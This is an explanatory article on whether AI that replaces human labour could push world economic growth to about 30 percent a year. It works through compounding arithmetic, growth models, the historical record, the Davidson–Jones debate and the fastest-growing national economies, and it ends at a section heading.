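# Could AI make the economy grow 30 percent a year?

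## Growth rates, doubling times and the sources of growth

Explosive growth is a hypothetical rise in the growth rate of the world economy to about ten times its present level, or roughly 30 percent a year. Researchers who think it possible expect it to come from artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most or all of the work people now do, including scientific research and running factories. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling about every 23 years. At 30 percent a year, it would double every 2.6 years. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether this can happen, how soon it might start and how long it could last. They disagree partly about AI, partly about economic theory, and partly because people use the same percentage for different quantities.

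### What the figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American figures, describes two equivalent ways to calculate it in its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)*. The first is to add up the value of everything that businesses and government produce and subtract the value of what they used up in producing it. If a baker buys a dollar of flour and sells the loaf for four dollars, the baker adds three dollars to GDP, and the miller and the farmer add the other dollar. The second is to add up spending: household consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports.

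Nominal (or current-dollar) GDP measures output at the prices of the day, so it rises when prices rise, even if nobody produces anything more. Real GDP removes the effect of inflation. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts American growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 6.2 percent in nominal terms and 4.3 percent in real terms. Both are annual rates, BEA's normal way of reporting quarterly growth, which show how much the economy would grow in a full year if the quarter's pace continued. Claims about explosive growth concern real output, because if prices rose by 30 percent and production stood still, nominal GDP would grow by 30 percent without making anyone better off.

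Gross world product (GWP) is GDP for the whole world. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, writes it as the number of people multiplied by their average income. GWP can therefore double if either population or average income doubles, and in the past it has grown through increases in both. Growth in GDP per person is closer to what most people mean by getting richer, because it leaves out population growth.

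These measures normally grow at different rates. American real GDP has grown by an average of 3.1 percent a year since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). *AI and Economic Growth*, by the Stanford economist Chad Jones (2025), shows that American income per person has stayed close to a trend of about 2 percent growth a year for 150 years. Most of the difference is population growth. The International Monetary Fund puts world growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Population accounts for perhaps a third of world growth today, so the choice of measure matters a good deal. It would hardly matter at 30 percent, because if the human population kept growing by about 1 percent a year, GWP per person would still grow by nearly 29 percent.

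### Where the 30 percent threshold comes from

Growth of 30 percent a year is ten times the recent world rate. The figure entered the debate through research at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, wanted to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, which the organisation defined as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that impact is hard to measure, Cotra translated it into a growth rate. In an interview with Filan (2021) for the AI research podcast AXRP, Cotra described AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25, and then keeps speeding up growth.

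Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, defines explosive growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) as growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year. He reports that Cotra's own draft used a range of about 20 to 30 percent. The definitions are only roughly consistent. Doubling every two and a half years requires growth of 32 percent a year, while an economy growing 20 percent a year takes 3.8 years to double.

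Thirty percent is a round number with no special significance in economic theory, but it marks a break with anything the world economy has done. Other writers draw the line at 10 or 15 percent. Davidson describes 30 percent growth as fitting ten years of ordinary growth into one. This is nearly right, since one year at 30 percent raises output as much as 8.9 years at 3 percent, and a decade at 30 percent as much as 89 years at 3 percent.

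### Doubling times and compounding

If an economy starts with output Y(0) and grows by a constant fraction g each year, each year's output is (1 + g) times the last, so after t years

Y(t) = Y(0) × (1 + g)^t

The doubling time T is the number of years after which Y(T) is twice Y(0). Dividing both sides by Y(0) leaves (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking the natural logarithm of each side turns the exponent into a multiplier, T × ln(1 + g) = ln 2, and so

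T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 2 percent annual growth, an economy doubles in ln(2) / ln(1.02) = 0.693 / 0.0198, or 35 years. The shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage rate works because ln(1 + g) is almost equal to g when g is small. At 30 percent the shortcut gives 2.3 years, which is a third of a year too short.

| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Output after 10 years (today = 1) | Output after 25 years (today = 1) |
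|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 33 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | 706 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 | 33.6 million |

After 25 years, an economy growing 30 percent a year would produce more than 20 times as much as one that started at the same size and grew 15 percent a year. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Chad Jones cited above) bases an argument on such multiples over 25 and 100 years.

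All these figures assume that growth compounds once a year. Mathematical models usually treat growth as continuous, with output rising at every instant in proportion to its current size. A 30 percent annual rate adds more to output over a year when it is applied in smaller steps. One step of 30 percent multiplies output by 1.30. Two half-year steps of 15 percent multiply it by 1.15 × 1.15, or 1.3225, because the second step also applies to what the first one added. Twelve monthly steps of 2.5 percent give 1.345. As the steps shrink towards zero, the result approaches e^0.3, which is 1.350. At a continuous rate r, output after t years is therefore Y(t) = Y(0) × e^(rt), and the doubling time is ln 2 / r.

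The choice between annual and continuous compounding matters little at ordinary growth rates but a lot at 30 percent. After 25 years at 3 percent, output is 2.09 times its starting level with annual compounding and 2.12 times with continuous compounding. At 30 percent, it is 706 times its starting level with annual compounding, doubling every 2.6 years, and 1,808 times with continuous compounding, doubling every 2.3 years. An annual growth rate g is equivalent to a continuous rate r = ln(1 + g), so growth of 30 percent a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 26.2 percent.

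Published statistics use both conventions. The official American figures compound a quarter's growth over four quarters. The economist James Hamilton's chart on Econbrowser plots a continuous rate, calculated as 400 times the quarterly change in the natural log of real GDP. For recent quarters the two differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But if output rose by 6.8 percent in a quarter, the official method would give 30 percent annual growth and Hamilton's would give about 26 percent.

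### Choosing a level first

Since people judge compound growth badly, the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend working backwards. Decide how much richer people will be at some future date, and only then calculate the growth rate that would get them there. If income is to reach M times its present level in n years, the rate is

g = M^(1/n) − 1

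For people to become twice as rich in 15 years, the economy must grow 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich in 15 years requires 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as they are today. Growth of 30 percent a year for the next 15 years would raise output to 51 times its present level.

Moll and Imas add that growth would have to rise from its present rate, so it would need to be faster than the average in the later years. Suppose the economy grows by 2 percent a year for the first five years. It must then grow by 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to be twice as large after 15 years, or by nearly 25 percent a year to be ten times as large.

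The method works well against the common error of hearing "15 percent" as a moderate improvement on 2. It cannot settle whether a tenfold increase will happen. People judge what income is plausible in 2041 from a lifetime of growth at around 2 percent or, in some countries, a period of catching up with richer ones, and AI might break with that experience. Moll and Imas base their own view, that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, on separate economic arguments.

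### A year, a decade, or growth that keeps accelerating

"Growth of 30 percent a year" can mean a single exceptional year, many such years in a row, or one moment while growth keeps accelerating, and each claim requires different evidence.

A definition of 30 percent growth in a single year has to account for recoveries. If a disaster cut world output by 30 percent and output grew 30 percent the following year, it would still be 9 percent below where it began. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) avoids this problem by requiring that real GWP in one year exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. In August 2026, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that American real GDP per person would grow by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. Their agreement, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*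 (2026), similarly compares each quarter with the highest quarter up to one year before, so a rebound like the one after Covid would not count. It also counts only human beings as population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

A single year of 30 percent growth could come from a one-time change. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case where firms quickly automate a large share of tasks. Output jumps to a higher level, and growth may then fall back. An economy that grew by 30 percent once and by 3 percent in each of the next nine years would be 1.7 times its original size after a decade. Ten years at 30 percent would make it 13.8 times as large. That sustained growth is closer to what the hosts describe in Hear This Idea's podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, where explosive growth means a "sustained period" at ten or more times the familiar rate.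 Ten years of 30 percent growth would need a cause that keeps operating while the economy doubles almost four times.

Accelerating growth, which economists also call superexponential, goes further. The growth rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger. Erdil and Besiroglu write the simplest version as a differential equation in which the yearly increase in output depends on output raised to some power c:

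dY/dt = a × Y^c

When c equals 1, the increase is always the same fraction of output and growth is exponential, as in the table above. When c is greater than 1, a larger economy grows at a faster percentage rate. If c is 2 and growth starts at 3 percent a year, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3 and the one after that 4.2. After 30 years the economy is ten times its original size and is growing at 30 percent a year. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time for all of them is finite, and output in the equation becomes infinite after 33 years and four months. Mathematicians call this pattern hyperbolic growth.

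No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop applying before that date. Davidson treats this as one of the objections to models of explosive growth, but notes that economists generally build growth models to work within limits, not as universal laws. The objection is sound against anyone who takes the end point literally. It is weaker against the claim that growth could pass through 30 percent on the way to some ceiling, because we can infer little about where the ceiling lies from the fact that output must be finite.

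### Labour, capital and ideas

To ask whether any of these paths is possible, economists use models in which a few inputs combine to make output. The usual ones are labour, meaning people's work; capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment; and the current state of technology, or the stock of useful ideas. A standard form is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. In a competitive economy the exponents match the shares of income that go to each input. Workers in the United States receive about 60 percent of national income, which makes α about 0.4.

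The exponent on capital is below 1, which means that capital has diminishing returns. With labour and technology fixed, doubling all the capital in the economy raises output by only 32 percent, since 2^0.4 is 1.32. Davidson imagines giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who could make the most use of them. Output rises, but a second billion helps somewhat less, and after ten billion another billion makes little difference because nobody is left to use them.

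Diminishing returns limit how much growth investment alone can produce. Each year people save part of output and turn it into new capital, while some of the old capital wears out. As the capital stock grows, wear grows in proportion but output grows more slowly, until new investment only replaces what wears out. For capital alone to sustain 30 percent growth in output, the capital stock would have to grow by 93 percent a year, while the output that funds the investment would grow by only 30 percent. In these models, lasting growth in income per person therefore has to come from technology.

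Technology behaves differently because many people can use an idea at once. Economists call such goods non-rival, and Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize for the insight that this property drives growth. Chad Jones points out that giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, whereas one new idea can make any number of workers more productive. For example, researchers had to design the mRNA vaccine against Covid only once, and billions of people benefited.

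Suppose someone built an exact copy of every factory and staffed each copy with equally skilled workers. Output would double without any new inventions, because the new factories could use the existing designs and methods. If technology doubled as well, output would quadruple in the equation above. Production has increasing returns to scale when doubling every input more than doubles output. Whether growth then accelerates depends on which inputs are "accumulable", Davidson's term for inputs that grow faster when output is higher. Capital is accumulable because people can invest more when they produce more. Labour in rich countries is not, since people there have not responded to higher incomes by having more children.

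Research also has diminishing returns. The number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years while income per person has grown at a steady rate, which suggests that each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last. Semi-endogenous growth models include this pattern. In Chad Jones's account of them, long-run income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people are searching for them, so income growth ultimately depends on population growth. AI matters to this theory because it might do the work of both employees and researchers, and people can make more of it by investing. Moll and Imas, who doubt that explosive growth is near, agree that standard growth theory does not limit growth to single digits once machines can replace labour.

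### The elasticity of substitution

How much machines can achieve while people still do part of the work depends on how well one input makes up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a cost-minimising producer uses when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is 0.5 and machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to workers, firms will use about 5 percent more machines per worker.

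A sandwich illustrates both ends of the scale. A cook who runs short of butter can use margarine with nearly the same result, so σ between the two is high. But a cook with two slices of bread can make only one sandwich, however much cheese there is, so σ between bread and cheese is close to zero.

The value of σ determines how much output rises when one input becomes abundant and the other does not. Suppose output depends equally on two tasks, and a machine makes one of them 100 times more productive. With σ = 2, total output rises about 30-fold. With σ = 1, as in the equation for capital and labour above, it rises tenfold. With σ = 0.5, it does not quite double, and no further improvement in the first task could make it more than double, because the unimproved task is a weak link. Chad Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times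 more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute.

Economists can look for evidence of σ in what people spend. When something becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, but its share of total spending rises only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the share falls. In Chad Jones's figures, the share of American GDP that goes to computers rose from about 2.5 to 3.1 percent in the boom of the 1990s and has since fallen to about 2 percent, although computers have become vastly more numerous and powerful. The later decline suggests that σ between computing and everything else is below 1, though the rise in the 1990s suggests the opposite. This evidence is indirect, because the share also depends on what new uses people find for computers. It also comes from machines that people had to operate,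 and AI may need much less human help.

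## Benjamin Jones's calculation and the historical record

Before publishing the 2021 report on explosive growth, Davidson asked several economists to review it. One was Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, who had written a paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones. Benjamin Jones praised the report's balance but thought it "very unlikely" that growth would reach 30 percent a year, partly because of what compound growth at that rate would produce.

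Benjamin Jones wrote in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* that at 30 percent annual growth, income per person doubles every 2.5 years, so people would be 1,000 times richer after 25 years. American income per person today is about 100 times the least a person can live on. Jones concluded that those 25 years would have to bring ten times all the technological and productivity gains of human history. Later in the exchange, he added that income would rise tenfold every 8.5 years and reach 250 billion times its starting level after a century.

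### Checking the figures

| At 30 percent a year | Jones's figure | Exact figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to double | 2.5 years | 2.64 years |
| Increase after 25 years | 1,000-fold | 706-fold |
| Time to rise 1,000-fold | 25 years | 26.3 years |
| Time to rise tenfold | 8.5 years | 8.8 years |
| Increase after 100 years | 250 billion-fold | 248 billion-fold |

All these differences come from rounding, even the one that looks too large for that. Rounding the doubling time down to 2.5 years gives exactly ten doublings in 25 years, and 2^10 is 1,024. The actual number of doublings is only 9.5. A 5 percent error in the doubling time therefore produces a 42 percent error in the result, but the 1,000-fold rise still arrives only 16 months later than Jones wrote. His figure for a century is almost exact, so he evidently calculated it as 1.3^100. Doubling every 2.5 years for a century would have given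 1.1 trillion.

Jones and Davidson also define the 30 percent differently, Jones as growth in income per person and Davidson as growth in gross world product (GWP). If GWP grew by 30 percent a year and population by 1 percent, income per person would rise 550-fold in 25 years.

The comparison with human history is less secure than the arithmetic. Jones gets "ten times" by dividing 1,000 by 100, and using the exact figure instead of 1,000 gives seven. But dividing one multiple by the other does not show how many times the past gains would be repeated. Incomes rose 100-fold between subsistence and the present American level. At 30 percent growth, each further 100-fold rise would take 17.6 years, so 25 years would hold 1.4 of them. The answer is far larger in absolute amounts. If subsistence is one unit of income, Americans have gained 99 units so far and would gain about 70,500 more in 25 years,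 over 700 times as much. Growth models measure progress in percentages, which favours the figure of 1.4, though even that means more proportional progress in a generation than in the whole of the past.

### How long the growth would last

Davidson replied that income per person leaves out much of early progress. Between 10,000 BC and AD 1500, average income rose very little, but population grew by orders of magnitude because better technology let the same land feed more people. He suggested comparing 30 percent growth with the past century, and estimated that ten years at that rate would bring as much technological progress as the last 100 years, when growth was 3 percent. The exact figure is 11.3 years.

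Jones called this a fair point and accepted that he might have overstated the comparison with all of history. He said that 25 years had been an arbitrary choice and that much depends on how long the growth lasts. He thought a century of it would be "practically the same" as a mathematical singularity, but a limited period such as a decade seemed more plausible to him. Davidson agreed that the claim becomes less plausible as the period gets longer. Their positions are closer than their first statements suggest, because a decade of 30 percent growth would multiply output by about 14.

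Davidson added that GDP might one day include consumption by AI systems and robots as well as by people. He thought this wider total could grow by 30 percent a year for longer. If so, GDP could keep growing rapidly after growth in human incomes had slowed.

Davidson also tried to make a 100-fold rise easier to imagine. World income averaged about $10,000 a person when he wrote, and some people consume more than $1 million a year. If everyone could buy what those people buy, GWP per person would be 100 times higher, and reaching that level in 18 years would take growth of about 30 percent a year. Davidson thought this would not require much new infrastructure. Nobody would have to invent the houses and aircraft that rich people use, but it is hard to accept that everyone could have them without much new infrastructure.

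Jones answered that this was a different claim. He had taken the report to mean 30 percent growth in the United States and other technologically advanced countries. Most countries have not adopted the technology that already exists, and average income in the United States is about 100 times that in the very poorest countries. Economists usually blame weak property rights, corruption and conflict, and Jones had seen no account of how AI would solve these problems. Davidson replied that poor countries also lack skilled labour, which AI could supply. Highly skilled people who move to a poor country typically earn almost as much there as they would in a rich one, which suggests that the poor country could use many more of them.

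Jones's other objections, about bottlenecks and about the cost and politics of replacing old equipment and jobs, do not depend on these multiples.

### Has growth risen tenfold before?

In his report, Davidson also argued from precedent. He noted that in data his colleague David Roodman used, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year in about 5000 BC, 0.3 percent in about 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took some 6,400 years and the second about 500. Anyone who assumed that growth would stay within its past range would have been wrong both times. Davidson concluded that another tenfold rise, from 3 to 30 percent, might be possible.

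Jones accepted that growth had accelerated a great deal, and gave an argument from the economist Lant Pritchett that does not depend on good ancient data. Incomes cannot have been below the starvation threshold for long. If American income is now 100 times that threshold and had always grown by 2 percent a year, Americans would have been at the threshold around 1790 and starving before then. Growth in income per person must therefore have been close to zero for most of history.

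Jones also considers the ratio a poor guide because the ancient growth rate is close to zero and nobody knows it exactly. Small changes in the estimate of that rate greatly alter the ratio but hardly affect the rise in percentage points.

| Assumed ancient growth | Ratio to 3% today | Next rate if the ratio repeats | Rise in percentage points | Next rate if the rise repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
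| 0.3% | 10 | 30% | 2.7 | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 90% | 2.9 | 5.9% |
| 0.03% | 100 | 300% | 2.97 | 6.0% |
| 0% | infinite | infinite | 3 | 6% |

On Jones's reading, history shows that growth can increase by about 3 points. A move from 3 to 30 percent would add 27.

Davidson conceded that the ratio was sensitive and said he would lean on it less. He then imagined two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3 percent, as it later did. The first says that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and could do so again. The second replies that the ratio depends on a doubtful ancient figure, that the evidence only shows growth rising by 0.3 points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years would be absurd.

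Davidson meant the story only as an answer to people who reject 30 percent because it sounds absurd, and it is a good one. It is weak evidence that growth will rise again, because he chose a date shortly before the largest acceleration on record. An economist who made the same argument in 1900 would have waited more than a century without seeing growth in the leading economies speed up.

Davidson's second answer was to count only growth rates that societies kept up while GWP doubled several times in a row. This excludes a growth rate of zero, which would make the ratio infinite. It also requires a very long record, because at 0.03 percent a year output takes 2,300 years to double. Three doublings take almost 7,000 years, most of them before anyone kept usable accounts.

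Research on England suggests that the two economists of 1600 might have had no earlier rise in growth to discuss. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a bad measure of it, because plague killed so many workers that the survivors' pay rose without any improvement in technology. After allowing for such swings, they found no productivity growth before 1600. The paper's 2021 working version puts growth at 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860, or about 0.2 and 0.5 percent a year. These figures cover one country and leave out output growth from a rising population, so they do not refute an estimate of 0.3 percent for the world in 1400. But they support Jones's view that the starting point may be zero, which would make the ratio meaningless.

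More recent accelerations were smaller than tenfold. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) compares growth in world GDP per person before and after two later waves of technology. The growth rate rose from 0.54 to 1.20 percent a year with the second industrial revolution of about 1870 to 1914, and from 1.20 to 2.50 percent with the digital revolution after 1970. Another doubling would bring it to about 5 percent, close to the result of adding Jones's 3 points. But the comparison doesn't prove that technology caused these rises. World averages also go up when poor countries catch up, and American income per person grew by about 2 percent a year throughout.

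### Smooth acceleration or a single step

Growth may have risen gradually over thousands of years, or it may have stayed close to zero and jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. Jones thought the acceleration was real in either case. The difference matters for forecasting because a gradual rise suggests a long-running cause that might speed up growth again.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed such a cause in 1993. More people have more ideas, better technology produces more food, and more food supports more people. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman uses the earlier equation for accelerating growth, rewritten to give the growth rate g:

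g = s × Y^B

Here s is a constant and B is one less than the exponent c in the earlier version, so growth accelerates whenever B is above 0. Kremer found a B of 1 for population. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for the world since 10,000 BC. With that value, the economy must become 66 times larger for its growth rate to rise tenfold.

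Roodman's curve reaches infinity in 2047 if it is extended into the future. In his full model, which allows for random shocks, the median date for the first year of growth above 30 percent is 2043. But the model's median for growth in 2020 is 7 percent, about double the normal rate of recent decades. Davidson thinks the model fails here because Kremer's loop broke in about 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. He expects the loop to return only if machines can take the place of the missing people.

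That explanation assumes that the loop drove growth before 1880, which the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he examined several sets of estimates, including archaeological ones that economists had not used before, and found very little support for a long accelerating trend. Most of the early numbers are close to guesses. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

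In the discussion below the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data. Growth seems to have been faster between AD 1 and 1500 than in the preceding 10,000 years, but the difference disappears if the estimate of world population in AD 1 is off by a factor of 1.5. An error of that size would change the estimated annual growth rate for those 15 centuries by 0.027 percentage points, almost as much as the ancient rate of 0.03 percent in Davidson's argument.

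Christiano still preferred the smooth curve because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, the only period with good data, and because a single curve needs fewer assumptions than a series of eras with different growth rates. The acceleration is weaker evidence than it looks, since Davidson observes that one slow step lasting from 1500 to 1900 would also produce rising growth throughout those centuries.

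Two further tests give conflicting results. Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BC: Eurasia (with its neighbours), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small, nearby Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population, as the theory predicts. A perfect match would occur by chance only once in 120 cases. But Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not have been the reason. Roodman's test of his own model counts against the theory. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of output reaching its actual 1820 level. He now thinks that growth may well come in episodes, and that all of them may be over.

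Even if growth has risen in steps, another step is still possible. The economist Robin Hanson divides the past into eras of steady growth. Based on the size of earlier jumps between eras, he expected that in the next one the economy might double within days or weeks. This is barely a forecast, because it rests on only two or three jumps. Davidson argues, more modestly, that anyone who thinks growth rises in steps must explain why there will be no more.

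The predicted dates also depend on how far back the data goes. Davidson refitted Roodman's model without the oldest figures. The estimated chance of explosive growth by 2100 was still above 50 percent with data from 1300 onwards, but not with data from 1600 onwards. The case for explosive growth this century from the historical trend alone therefore rests partly on figures from before 1600, which Garfinkel trusts least.

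### The fastest national growth on record

Individual countries have grown much faster than the world as a whole. According to official figures, at least one country has grown faster than 10 percent a year, contrary to a claim Davidson repeats in setting out the objection that 30 percent is far outside experience.

| | Average growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Output after 10 years at that rate (start = 1) |
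|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1979–2023 | 8.9% | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| Japan, 1955–1970 | 11.2% | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| Equatorial Guinea, decade to about 2005 | 37% | 2.2 | 23 |

China has sustained fast growth the longest. Xinhua's *China ranks first in driving world economic growth from 1979 to 2023* (2024) cites the Chinese statistics bureau's figure of 8.9 percent average annual growth over that period, compared with 3 percent for the world. At 8.9 percent a year, output rises about 46-fold in 45 years. Japan grew faster for a shorter time. *80 Years after the End of WWII*, from the Japanese government research institute RIETI, reports that real GDP rose 4.9-fold in the 15 years to 1970, which works out at 11.2 percent a year.

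Long runs of fast growth are rare. The *Growth Report*, by an international commission on growth and development, counted 13 economies since 1950 that had grown by an average of at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or longer. Growth of 7 percent a year multiplies output by 5.4 over 25 years, while growth of 30 percent would multiply it by 706. Werker (2012) lists countries that averaged 10 percent or more over eight years, and several of them grew under special circumstances. Angola and Azerbaijan were recovering from wars and had oil. Armenia had market reforms and money coming in from abroad.

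Equatorial Guinea, a small country in Central Africa, did exceed 30 percent. It began producing oil in 1995, and the IMF (2006) put its average growth over the following decade at 37 percent a year. The IMF (2005) had given 31 percent for the period up to 2003. These averages are hard to reconcile, because growth was 30 percent in 2004 and 6.5 percent in 2005, which should have lowered the figure. The IMF may have revised its estimates for the early years. Either way, the country grew by about 30 percent a year for most of a decade, and Guyana has since had a similar oil boom.

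Equatorial Guinea's boom shows that official statistics can record explosive growth, but it is weak evidence about whether the world could achieve it. The country's daily production of oil and gas rose from 6,000 barrels to 282,000 in eight years, and foreign buyers took the oil. The rest of the economy was growing by 10 or 11 percent a year towards the end of the boom. The world has no outside customers, and to grow that fast it would have to raise its output of almost everything. The IMF also noted that living standards for most people had not improved in line with average income. The country's stock of buildings and equipment grew more than 100-fold between 1995 and 2020, according to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update 2025* (2025), but it has been shrinking since 2014 as oil revenue and public investment have fallen.

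Growth in China and Japan was closer to what an AI boom would involve, because it reached most of the economy. Davidson finds this somewhat encouraging, since 30 percent is only three times the rate that large economies have already reached. But both countries were catching up with richer ones and could adopt methods already invented elsewhere. Japan's growth fell to around 5 percent in the early 1970s and to between 1 and 3 percent after the early 1990s, according to *Japan's High-Growth Postwar Period*, a research note from the Cabinet Office's economic institute. The National Bureau of Statistics (2025) gives a final figure of 5.0 percent for China's growth in 2024.

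Even with the inventions already available, these countries needed six to eight years to double their output. Much of that time went into building factories, power stations and roads and training people to run them. An AI boom would face the same delays as long as people had to do that work.

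## The case for 30 percent growth: machines that replace labour

The main argument for explosive growth is that machines could replace workers, whose numbers can't be increased quickly to meet demand. A haulage firm that wants more lorries can order them, and the lorry factories will expand to meet its orders. But if every firm wants more drivers at once, they can only hire them away from other work. That shortage of people is why capital has diminishing returns. If machines could drive the lorries, run the factories and repair each other, investment would increase every input together, and the returns would stop diminishing.

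This argument depends only on machines being able to do people's work at a low enough cost, though many supporters also expect AI to speed up research.

### When capital does all the work

Call the capital stock K and yearly output Y. People invest a share s of output, and a share δ of the existing capital wears out, so the capital stock changes each year by sY − δK. Dividing this by K gives the growth rate of capital:

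g = s(Y/K) − δ

Today, diminishing returns lower output per unit of capital (Y/K) as capital accumulates. Under full automation, Y/K can stay constant, so output can grow as fast as capital for as long as people keep investing.

Suppose people invest 25 percent of output, every $3 of capital produces $1 of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out annually, roughly as in a rich country today. Output then grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent a year. A fully automated economy could keep growing at this rate with a shrinking population and no new ideas. But this is no faster than the world economy grows now, so full automation is not enough for explosive growth.

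To reach 30 percent, s(Y/K) must equal 0.35. The more people invest, the less productive capital has to be:

| Share of output invested | Output per unit of capital needed for 30% growth | Time in which capital produces its own cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.40 | 9 months |
| 50% | 0.70 | 17 months |
| 75% | 0.47 | 26 months |
| 100% | 0.35 | 34 months |

If capital yields a third of its cost each year, the economy could grow by only 28 percent a year even if people invested everything they produced. The case for explosive growth depends on how far cheap computing and robots could raise output per unit of capital.

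### Economists' models and their authors' odds

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey models of such an economy and find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. In their simplest case, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

Y = aK + bL

They interpret a as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As machines accumulate, the human contribution bL becomes a negligible share of output, and growth approaches sa − δ. If engineers keep improving the machines, a rises and growth accelerates. For example, the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

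The size of the effect depends on a. With a at one third, this model gives the same 3.3 percent as the worked example. Trammell and Korinek make an explicit exception for machines that copy themselves slowly. Their survey is more informative about what could stop the process once it is fast. People might save less as they got richer, but this would prevent acceleration only if they also became ever less willing to postpone consumption. If engineers can build machines that do all work at some price, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying, even if they stay expensive. That is a reason to expect full automation someday, though not in any particular decade.

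*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which firms automate more tasks as they collect data, and data has diminishing returns. In the model, growth eventually stops if the capital stock is fixed, but output becomes infinite in finite time if people can invest in more capital.

Davidson's 2021 report relied partly on the same kind of model. He noted that models designed to explain the steady growth of the past century typically produce explosive growth once capital can replace labour. He also drew on history, arguing among other things that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another acceleration.

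Davidson also found steady growth hard to explain. In many models, income grows at a constant rate only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and any deviation sends growth towards zero or infinity. He put about 75 percent probability on the semi-endogenous explanation, in which steady income growth has depended on a growing population. Since population growth is slowing, that theory implies slower growth without advanced AI and explosive growth with it. Davidson considered both outcomes plausible.

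Davidson called explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu report his tentative probability as 30 percent, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Cotra had been much more confident, putting the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80 percent. The experts in a survey Davidson consulted were far more sceptical than either. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that GDP per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. But they received no information about advanced AI in the survey, and on average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

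Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at about even, again assuming AI that can do nearly all work. They identify three drivers. AI workers would restore increasing returns to scale, because labour, capital and ideas could all grow with output. The number of AI workers could also rise fast enough to cause explosive growth even without new ideas. Finally, rapid automation could cause a one-time jump in output, even if growth later fell back.

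They examine nine objections and judge each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to block explosive growth. On regulation, for example, they cite England's ban on letting new industrial machinery and skilled workers leave the country, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s until the government repealed it in the 1840s.

Even if no single obstacle is likely to block explosive growth, the chance that at least one will can be high. If each of the nine had a 10 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the economy would get past all of them only 39 percent of the time. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the obstacles are not independent. If AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will help people get around most of them, and if it does not, several will probably hold growth back together. They consider any probability of explosive growth below 20 percent unreasonably low. These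 are judgements, and they also warn against high confidence, because the models have never been tested on an economy like this one.

### What an AI worker would cost

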